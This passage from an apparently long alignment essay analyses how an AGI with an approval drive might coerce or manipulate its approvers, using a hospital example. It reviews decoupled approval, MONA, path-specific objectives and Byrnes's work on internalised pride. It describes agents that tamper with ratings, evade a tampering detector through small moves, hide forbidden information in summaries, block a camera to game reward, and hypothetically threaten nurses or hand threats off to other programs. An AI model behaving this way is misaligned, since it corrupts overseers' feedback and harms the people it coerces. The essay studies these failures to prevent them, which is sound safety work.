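where c is the distortion caused by what the agent has done. It can be any size, but it has to be the same whatever the question is about. Because the agent picks its act and its question independently, every act it asks about receives the same distortion on average, and the differences between average ratings are the true differences. For one version of the algorithm, the researchers proved that the average update is exactly what it would have been without any tampering.

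The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the approver's rating, so an agent could change the rating by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the rating was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
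| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the act taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with ratings that nobody could corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% tampering rate in the last row is presumably accidental, because tampering couldn't affect that agent's training. Decoupled approval matched that rate. A second version of the algorithm had a 12% rate, compared with 26% when the approver rated the action the agent took.

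The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Any plan to catch coercion could run into the same problem.

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from maximising each rating by itself. Agents trained that way without decoupling tampered only when they happened to come across the blocks while collecting apples. A hospital's AGI would come across its approvers all day, so decoupling might matter more there. The approver in these experiments was a neural network that already knew the task and couldn't be afraid, so the experiments didn't test how fear would distort people's answers.

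### A threat under decoupled training

Whether decoupling would work at the hospital depends on how fear affects a nurse's ratings. Suppose her true rating would be 3 for honest work and −5 for a threat, but a threat frightens her into answering 10. The table uses these invented numbers to show the average rating each act receives if the AGI carries out each one half the time and asks about each one half the time.

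| Training, and the effect of a threat | Honest work | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 10 |
| Decoupled; she answers 10 to every question | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Decoupled; every answer goes up by 15 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Decoupled; she answers 10 only to questions about threats | 3 | 2.5 |
| Decoupled; the same, and her fear never wears off | 3 | 10 |

Ordinary training favours the threat. With decoupling, if fear makes her answer 10 to everything, honest work averages (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 and the threat averages (−5 + 10)/2 = 2.5, so training favours honest work. Uesato and colleagues assume a slightly different distortion, which here would add 15 to every answer and preserve the true difference of 8 between the two acts however often the AGI makes threats. When fear instead replaces every answer with 10, the difference shrinks as threats become more common, and it disappears if the AGI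 only makes threats.

Real fear is probably more selective. A frightened nurse might still feel able to say that a rota was poor, but not that the AGI shouldn't threaten people. If fear affects only her ratings of threats, and the AGI makes threats a share p of the time, the threat does better than honest work when

−5(1 − p) + 10p > 3

which means that p is above 8/15, or about 53%. If threats are rarer than that, training makes them rarer still, and if they are more common, it makes them more common.

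Uesato and colleagues call an act like this "self-aggrandizing" because taking it raises the rating the approver gives when asked about that same act. They concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that decoupling can still prevent tampering if the agent seldom picks self-aggrandizing acts. The 53% threshold supports this suspicion, since an AGI with decent habits would start far below it.

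But the threshold can be much lower. Suppose the AGI gives a critic a bad shift with a plausible excuse, and an unafraid nurse would rate this at 2, only slightly worse than honest work. Giving the bad shift then does better than honest work once the AGI chooses it more than 12.5% of the time.

Fear also lasts. If a single threat of the original kind distorts the nurse's ratings of threats for the next twenty questions, the AGI needs to make threats only about 4% of the time for training to favour them. If she never gets over it, one threat is enough, because from then on she rates threats at 10 and honest work at 3, and training favours threats however rarely the AGI makes them. An agent that learns by trial and error might make that one threat by accident.

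### Approving a plan before it happens

The designers could avoid some of this by having people judge acts before they happen. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea in the 2010s under the name "approval-directed agents". Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, who does whatever his overseer Hugh would rate most highly. Hugh needn't actually rate everything, because the rating can be the one he would give if he had powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time to think and hindsight.

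Arthur tries to pick the act that Hugh's judgement already favours, so he gains nothing by changing that judgement to get a yes. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes, borrowing from Abram Demski, compares this to an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function and so gains nothing by editing that function. Similarly, an agent that wants a high rating from a person may brainwash them, but that plan scores badly if the person judges it as they are now, before any brainwashing. Dan would have rejected the plan to alter his brain, so his later adoration wouldn't count in the plan's favour.

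This also helps with the forceful interrogation that worried Everitt and colleagues. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* considers an agent that could take its user's brain apart to learn exactly what the user wants, and points out that the agent would hardly need to learn more to know that the user would object. Arbital's *Act based agents* makes the same argument about killing the user, which an agent with even the vaguest understanding of people would rule out. The same is probably true of open threats. But an agent would need to understand people well to see that its overseer would object to a run of bad shifts with plausible excuses.

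Byrnes discusses two difficulties that Demski raised. First, a real person can't inspect billions of plans, most of them written in terms that only the AGI understands, so the AGI needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which may differ from him in ways that matter. Second, if Hugh doesn't understand a plan, his approval is a poor guide to whether it is good. Christiano had ideas for solving both, but Byrnes doesn't think they would work and doesn't claim to have another solution.

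### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary training scores each step by

reward now + expected later rewards

whereas MONA scores it by

reward now + the approver's estimate of how useful the step will be

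The agent can still learn to do things that bring benefits much later, but only if the approver can see in advance why they are a good idea.

Suppose the AGI could cut the shifts of a nurse who had complained. A manager rating plans in advance would give this −5 and an ordinary shift plan 3. The cut would frighten the rest of the ward into raising its ratings by 1 on each of the next 20 days. Ordinary training that counted later rewards in full would score the cut at −5 + 20 = 15 and favour it over the ordinary plan. MONA would leave out the later rewards and score it at −5. Even if the manager didn't notice the threat and rated the cut 3, the AGI would have no reason under MONA to prefer it to the ordinary plan.

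Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three simplified settings, in which ordinary training and MONA used the same ratings.

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got reward for correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model trained with MONA got less reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.
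- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA didn't.
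- An agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could get paid for both. With MONA, it pushed in a single box.

Of these experiments, the loan experiment comes closest to showing an agent influencing its approver. In one variation, a separate, unchanging model made the loan decisions, and the researchers based their approval of each summary on how that model's decision turned out. Although the training was still short-sighted, the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the other model took nationality into account without being told it. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on what happens when the agent carries it out.

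The human-like approval drive that Byrnes describes responds to how people seem to feel about the agent, which depends partly on what the agent has done. To use MONA, the designers would have to replace the reactions the AGI sees after it acts with the opinion of someone who considers the plan beforehand. This would be safer, but the resulting drive would be much less like wanting to be liked.

The designers would also need to choose carefully who judges the agent's steps, and how. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to produce the approval by how safe they are. Among the safest is for the overseer to predict how useful a step will be without watching what the agent does next. If she relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, the traders may foresee a trick and bet on its success without telling her about it. At the hospital, they might correctly predict that cutting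 a critic's shifts would improve the ward's ratings, and the AGI would get approval for cutting them. In the least safe method, the overseer lets the whole plan play out and rates the result, as in ordinary training.

MONA's drawback is that an agent trained with it won't learn good strategies that nobody understands. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only later that it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play that move. Likewise, the AGI would get no credit for a rota that was better for reasons its managers couldn't follow. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks were still small enough for monitoring to be the better option.

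More seriously, MONA does nothing about tricks that take only one step. The agent still has a reason to make the approver overrate the current step. If the AGI can attach a threat to the proposal itself, so that the manager reads "approve this or lose your leave" before rating it, the coercion takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest steps that people can evaluate accurately, but even a short message can contain a threat. They also point out that MONA only removes the encouragement that training gives to multi-step tricks. A model that had learned from stories to intimidate people might do it anyway.

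### Leaving fear out of the calculation

An agent could also plan far ahead and still ignore one way of getting reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it's hard to say what we want for it and easy for a motivated agent to do damage there. Their examples include people's political beliefs. They train the agent on the reward it would have got if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. This removes every chain in the causal diagram that runs through the delicate part.

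Their simplest example is close to coercion. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person would stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round.

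At the hospital, the designers could treat the nurses' fear as delicate. Suppose a good rota gets a rating of 3. A harsh rota would get 2 from nurses who weren't afraid, but fear raises its rating to 10. An ordinary AGI would compare 10 with 3 and choose the harsh rota, while a path-specific AGI would compare 2 with 3 and choose the good one.

This solution is attractive because it specifies what we want the AGI to leave alone, but it requires someone to estimate what a frightened ward would have said without the fear. The three researchers show that, in general, no experiment can settle such estimates beyond a single time step, though they can be made in a simulation. They also note that psychological states are hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice.

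An approval drive makes that choice especially awkward because honest service also works by changing what nurses think of the AGI. The designers therefore can't treat the nurses' whole opinion as delicate and still reward the AGI for improving it. They could score the AGI's work against a fixed model of what each nurse wants from a rota, but then the AGI would be satisfying that model rather than seeking her approval. Or they could block only the influence of fear and misleading information, but they would then need to tell whether a nurse was persuaded by good work or by a misleading account of it.

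Leaving fear out of the calculation also doesn't stop the AGI from causing it. In a simulated recommendation service, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but it didn't stop the drift, because users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say their method is safe only where an agent is unlikely to do harm that it has no incentive to do. Fear probably doesn't meet that condition. Cath became afraid without ever receiving a threat, and an AGI that controls people's pay could easily frighten them without meaning to.

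Once people were afraid of an AGI, it might take advantage of their fear. When the researchers made their ice-cream agent act at random 10% of the time, it occasionally knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the shorter route. They think this flexibility is often desirable. But if a hospital AGI accidentally frightened a ward and took the current level of fear as its starting point, it could then push through harsh rotas that nobody dared to oppose.

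### Immediate or eventual approval

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a dilemma between flattery now and brainwashing later. His example is an AGI asked for a plan to make superintelligence safe. If the AGI wants people to be pleased with its answer soon, it will try to be convincing instead of correct. Wrong plans can convince even experts, who disagree so much about such plans that some of them must already believe in wrong ones. If the AGI wants people to be pleased eventually, it has a reason to take over the world and change their minds by force.

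The dilemma conflates when the AGI gets its reward with how far ahead the approver looks. MONA and approval-directed agents separate the two. The AGI gets its reward now, from someone who is thinking about the distant future. It can therefore care about a plan's long-term effects, as far as the approver foresees them, without gaining anything from what people will say later.

| Method | Reason to flatter or mislead now | Reason to control people later |
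|---|---|---|
| Asking people in hindsight | Reduces it | Increases it |
| Decoupled approval | Removes the gain from disturbing a rating, but not from acts that only look good | Removes it if fear distorts all ratings equally |
| Approval-directed agents | Removes it if the overseer, or the substitute, sees through the flattery | Removes it if the substitute matches the overseer |
| MONA | Leaves it in place | Removes it if approval doesn't depend on outcomes |
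| Path-specific objectives | Removes it if the designers block that route | Removes it if the designers block that route |

So these methods deal much better with brainwashing than with flattery. Dealing with brainwashing matters more for preventing coercion, because most of the ways an AGI might intimidate a ward involve doing something unpleasant now to get praise later. But the methods barely help with Byrnes's example. An AGI trained with MONA to write a safety plan would still get the most reward for the plan that seemed best to its approver, which might be one that was convincing but wrong.

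Hindsight would help detect single-step tricks because it gives people a chance to discover that they were misled, as in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues argue against using it for future superhuman systems, because it rewards the agent for whatever makes people pleased afterwards. They prefer to use foresight and find other ways to detect these tricks. Their argument seems right for an AGI with power over its approvers.

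### An agent that keeps learning

Separating approval from the AGI's influence over the approver is harder if the AGI keeps learning after the hospital deploys it. Developers can train a chatbot on ratings from people it will never meet again and then stop updating it. A brain-like AGI would keep learning from people on the ward who remembered how it had treated them, and those memories could affect whether they approved of it.

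Decoupled approval would need a constant supply of ratings. The agents in the apple experiments trained for about 100 million steps, which is possible with a simulated approver but not with nurses. Uesato and colleagues point to related methods that learned simple games from under 15 minutes of human feedback, so far fewer ratings could be enough. Lasting fear is a worse problem, since the same nurses would answer questions for years and a single threat could distort all their later answers about threats.

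MONA would be vulnerable to a slower version of the mistake that revived cheating in the loan experiment. Suppose the AGI cuts a critic's shifts for an apparently innocent reason, and the ward's ratings go up. The manager notices, concludes that such cuts are good for morale, and rates the next one higher. Training then makes cuts more common. The AGI never aimed at this result, but the consequences of its acts have affected its reward by changing what the manager approves of. She could avoid this by refusing to learn from results, but she would then manage the ward badly.

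With path-specific objectives, the designers have to decide what an unafraid nurse would think, and this gets harder with time. After a month, they could use her opinions from before the AGI arrived. After five years, her opinions would have changed, partly for good reasons, and nobody would know what she would have thought without the AGI. If the designers kept updating the starting point, it would gradually include whatever fear had built up. Byrnes found a similar problem with keeping labelled emotions up to date.

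The most practical arrangement for a deployed AGI might be to get its ratings from people it has no power over, such as experienced nurses at another hospital, who would judge its proposals before it acted on them. Threats on the ward couldn't distort their ratings. But they would know less about the ward, and the AGI could still mislead them in what it wrote. The arrangement would also fail if the AGI, or copies of it, came to run their hospital too.

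## Internalised standards in place of live approval

Getting ratings from another hospital would protect the judges from the AGI's threats, but the AGI would still depend on judges. People sometimes keep to a standard when nobody is judging them. A night nurse may report her own medication error that nobody else would have noticed. An AGI with a motive like hers would gain nothing by frightening people into praising it, because it wouldn't be seeking their praise.

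### How imagined approval becomes pride

Byrnes thinks that in people this motive grows out of the drive for approval, which also responds to imagined reactions, and he explains pride this way. Imagining that a friend is impressed gives only a faint version of the reward, but you can do it at any moment. He wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

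He explains self-image in a similar way. When you think about yourself, you usually picture yourself from outside, and the picture feels good or bad depending on what people you admire would think of it. Someone whose friends all praise long walks will probably regard walking as what she really wants to do and reading in bed as a bad habit, though it would be the other way round if her friends were bookish.

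*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* applies the idea of internalised standards to deception. Alex is proud of being honest because he admires a man called Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's praise, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. If the trick worked, Hugh would be pleased. But Alex has to consider the plan before carrying it out, and the Hugh he imagines at that point knows about the trick and is appalled, so the plan feels bad to Alex. He resembles one of Christiano's approval-directed agents, except that his judge is imagined.

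The judge doesn't have to exist. Byrnes points out that people can care how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them, and that this gives them no reason to brainwash the cartoon character. Suppose the hospital's AGI admires the head nurse in an old television series, who never bullied anyone. It can't threaten her or cut her shifts. When it thinks about frightening Ben, it imagines her disgust, and gaining more power over the hospital wouldn't change that.

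Internalised standards remove the AGI's reason to coerce its judge, but it could still have reasons to coerce other people. Byrnes says in a footnote that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway, if other considerations outweighed his pride. Frightening Ben into silence about its mistake gained the AGI 6 overall, so shame would have to outweigh that gain to prevent it. Shame can recur, so if the AGI remembered Ben once a day and each memory subtracted 0.5, the total would pass 6 within a fortnight. But an AGI that expected this could pass Ben's case to another program and never look at the result.

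The standard may also favour coercion. An AGI that admired a surgeon who believed in keeping junior staff scared could take pride in frightening nurses, even with nobody watching. A reader of the *Act-based* post also suggested that an AGI might seek approval from a collective of AGIs instead of people, and that the collective's values might drift.

Imagined judges are also easy to reinterpret. The AGI might gradually persuade itself that the television nurse would have understood about Ben. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that an agent wouldn't deliberately deceive itself about something it values. A supervillain who wanted to blow up the moon wouldn't make himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge the plan to deceive himself by what he cares about now. A reader replied that people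 deceive themselves about things they value all the time. The reader seems right about gradual self-deception, which nobody has to plan.

### Whether decency depends on getting caught

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates with himself whether pride would survive an extreme imbalance of power. His pessimistic side argues that he is honest because he can imagine getting caught, and that a superintelligence could think of lies it couldn't imagine getting caught in.

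Some psychology supports the pessimist. In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2019) argue that people punish wrongdoers even in anonymous, one-off encounters because they often rely on a rule of thumb that their reputation is at stake. If honesty works the same way, some human decency depends on a rule of thumb that a more careful agent would drop. But their argument concerns outrage and punishment, so extending it to honesty is a guess.

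Byrnes grants that something like this happens, though he is confident of it only in the short term. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the anxiety, and knowing that nobody will find out about a lie doesn't immediately stop it from feeling bad.

The optimist notes that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet will happily disagree with someone in public when he is confident he's right, knowing they will think less of him. If he feared disapproval, he would worry less about the lie and more about the disagreement. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is afraid of failing to be honest and correct, and he can fail at that in private too. The optimist adds that a ruthless AGI that was merely afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a very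 good plan.

The earlier break-even example left out pride, and adding it shows what the two sides disagree about. Intimidation netted 8 − 50d, where d was the chance of retaliation, and earning respect netted 3. If shame is only one of the costs of getting caught, as the pessimist thinks, it disappears when d reaches zero. If pride is a separate motive, intimidation has an extra cost p and nets

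8 − 50d − p

so any p above 5 makes earning respect the better choice, even for an AGI that nobody could catch.

The pessimist replies that pride may last only if real people occasionally reinforce it, since people's behaviour deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist suggests finding the mechanism behind this and adjusting it so that an AGI wouldn't need the reinforcement. Byrnes tentatively concludes that motives of this kind can survive extreme imbalances of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

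### How good the evidence is

Most of the evidence is Byrnes's introspection. He describes himself as more neurotic than most people and says his experience of honesty may not be typical.

A reader asked Byrnes whether people who seem devoted to the truth might be pursuing status without knowing it. Byrnes thinks genes would have to build a very specific kind of self-deception for this to happen, which he considers impossible because, in his theory, the cortex learns from scratch. He compares it to editing an image classifier's training code to make it confused about the tyres of one model of car and nothing else. The argument is reasonable if his theory is right, but it isn't independent evidence for that theory.

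Byrnes also uses a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025). An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he will never meet and prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV. He would press it. Omega returns each day with a worse offer, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his wife. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know.

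Byrnes contrasts himself with an AGI whose reward depends only on outward behaviour. Each time the AGI gets away with breaking a rule, it learns that rule-breaking is rewarded, and it moves on to worse things. Byrnes doesn't escalate like this, because merely thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant for him. His restraint comes from sympathy, but on his theory pride works the same way, since both respond to what a person is thinking.

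One reader doubted that everyone would refuse, and guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing. The reader thought people behave well largely because they depend on one another and others usually catch them when they misbehave. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible.

Even this modest claim is hard to establish for extreme power. The optimist's example is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. He is an awkward example when the question is coercion, because his government held political opponents for years without trial. When Byrnes asked a chatbot for rulers whom power hadn't corrupted, it suggested Lee and five others, including Marcus Aurelius and Nelson Mandela, but Byrnes says he doesn't know much about any of them.

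None of these rulers was as far beyond the reach of other people as a superintelligence might be. A reader of the *Act-based* post suggested that people may do good partly because they are limited, including in intelligence. Designers could impose similar limits on an AGI, but someone else would copy the design and remove them. Byrnes answers that if a few people sometimes act on pride, even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it, then a brain can do it, and he can try to find out how. That is a good reason to study pride, but it isn't evidence that pride would keep guiding an AGI's behaviour.

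Anthropic found that a model blackmailed people less often after training on stories and documents about good behaviour, which may be the closest thing to an experiment on internalised standards. So a model can adopt a standard without anyone rating its behaviour, and the standard can make it less coercive. But the model learned by imitating text, and nobody has shown that it felt anything like pride.

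### Two routes to pride

Even if pride can survive great power, the designers have to make the AGI proud of the right things. In the *Notes*, Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine expert.

In the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think knowing about wine is impressive. He talks about wine, sees that they are pleased, and later feels proud when he imagines them being pleased.

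In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves wine. When he meets someone else who is excited about it, he finds that person exciting and starts to admire them. He then feels proud of being the kind of person they would admire. Byrnes suspects that cross-talk between thoughts also plays a part, so that your own delight in a subject makes it feel as though other people must be delighted too. He used to describe this as a mistaken belief, which a clever AGI would soon correct. He now leans towards a mechanism that doesn't need a false belief and so might last, but he is still quite uncertain.

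Byrnes is less hopeful about the person-first route. It sounds more useful because the designers could choose whom the AGI admired, but they couldn't choose what it learned from that person. If it admires Hugh, Hugh will sometimes approve of it when honesty isn't involved, but he will express approval every time. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to acquire an ordinary status drive and cheat for approval, in which case its pride would do little to restrain it.

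The designers could try to let the AGI earn approval by good means first, and lock in its values before it discovered bad means. Byrnes doubts there would be a good moment to lock them in, because he thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

He would build an AGI that hates confusion and enjoys understanding things for the desire-first route. Those desires alone wouldn't make it safe, because any agent with goals has reasons to avoid confusion. But he thinks they could develop into pride in finding the truth and sharing it, as he believes happened to him. The resulting "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" would tell people things they didn't want to hear. An AGI proud of being helpful would probably flatter them instead, since most people don't think it kind to keep pressing a disagreement.

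Byrnes admits he may like this idea partly because it resembles him. Part of him sees it as a Rube Goldberg plan and doubts that anything so convoluted would stay stable in a world of new technologies and huge differences in power. But he is also encouraged that studying people turned up a plan he would never have invented, and he hopes there is a simpler way to describe it.

The plan has a gap in its safeguards against coerced deference, which Byrnes doesn't discuss. Pride in honesty would discourage the AGI from flattering nurses, hiding its mistakes or inventing satisfied colleagues. But it wouldn't rule out open threats, because a threat such as "Praise me or lose your leave" can be honest. An AGI that loved understanding would have some reason not to frighten the staff, since frightened people hide information, but it might also be tempted to force the information out of them.

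Pride in being compassionate would be more relevant, and Byrnes thinks people may acquire it by something like the desire-first route. Everyone learns that it's good to be around people who are compassionate towards them, and this turns into admiration for compassion and then pride in showing it. But an AGI that nobody could hurt would have less reason to value other people's compassion.

### When correction corrupts the standard

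If the AGI starts work with good standards, its designers still have to decide whether people's approval should keep correcting those standards. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two kinds of learning in a brain-like AGI. One improves its beliefs. If it learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, it doesn't want anything new. The other adjusts its gut reactions about what is good or bad to fit the reward it has received. A simple version of the second kind is

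new reaction = old reaction + α × (reward − old reaction)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the reactions change.

Live approval could corrupt the AGI's standard, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. In the AGI's early months, nurses go quiet when it joins a meeting because it has annoyed them, so its reaction to silence is −5. Later it controls their shifts, and they go quiet because they are afraid. They then praise it convincingly, which is worth 4. With α = 0.1, its reaction to silence turns positive after eight of these meetings. After 21, it is above 3, the rating that honest work earned in earlier examples. The AGI has learned to count submission as respect, although no one has changed its code.

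Critics could correct this, but there would have to be a lot of them. If a share s of the meetings ends in open criticism worth −4, the reaction settles at around

4(1 − s) − 4s = 4 − 8s

which is negative only if more than half the meetings end that way. A frightened ward won't produce that much criticism. The AGI could also exploit the process on purpose once it understood it. Byrnes imagines one reasoning, "I'll force the humans to give positive feedback by kidnapping their families."

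The designers could instead set α to zero after the early months. The AGI would still dislike silence, but its beliefs would keep changing, and so would the concepts its standards rely on. Suppose the fixed rule is that being respected is good. At first, the AGI's idea of respect includes nurses asking for its advice, thanking it and going along with its decisions. As its power grows, it sees people go along with it thousands of times but rarely sees them ask for advice, so going along becomes the core of the idea. People already use "respect" in this sense for what a gangster gets from his neighbours. The AGI would then judge submission to be good under the same fixed rule.

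Byrnes thinks people would notice the problem more easily because they can consult their own social drives. When you ask whether some strange new situation is really an example of human flourishing, you imagine it and see how you feel. An AGI without such drives has only the concept of flourishing, so he expects it to make blatant mistakes. A reader replied that language models like Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes thinks they can do this because they imitate human writing, which he doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to do.

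People also seem to partly solve this problem by updating only under certain conditions. In Byrnes's account, the part of the brain that learns to recognise other people updates only when somebody is physically present, so people don't unlearn compassion by getting away with harming those who are absent. A hospital could similarly let the AGI's standards update only on approval from people the AGI can't punish. In the example, the frightened praise would then not affect its reaction to silence. But there would be fewer such people as the AGI's power grew, and its concepts would still change.

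In the *Notes*, Byrnes writes that he had been associating paused updates with kindness, but now thinks that pausing by itself produces things like phobias and caution. He refuses Omega's last offer because his reward responds to whether he believes the aliens are happy. An AGI whose dislike of threats was merely frozen in place might react to threats as some people react to spiders, and look for ways to avoid the feeling.

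A reader of *Perils* made a similar objection with the example of a man whose quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. He is happy to wear a mask, because disliking the smell gives him no reason to make sure he keeps smelling it. In the same way, an AGI that feels ashamed whenever it threatens someone could leave the threats to another program. Byrnes, arguing the optimistic side, would answer that pride can be more long-term than this, because it can concern what sort of force you are in the world over your whole life. An AGI with that kind of pride would not like to see itself as something that had handed its threats to another program.

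An AGI with such far-sighted pride might turn down power. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI that was proud of never bullying anyone could refuse control over pay for a similar reason. The same foresight can protect bad values, since an AGI that already enjoyed others' submission could avoid critics who might change its mind.

Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma intuitively unacceptable. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do, and trust the AGI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. For an approval drive, the outcome depends heavily on when the AGI gains power over its approvers. An AGI that has a firm standard against coercion by then has a reason to protect the nurses who correct it, while one that already counts submission as respect has a reason to silence them.
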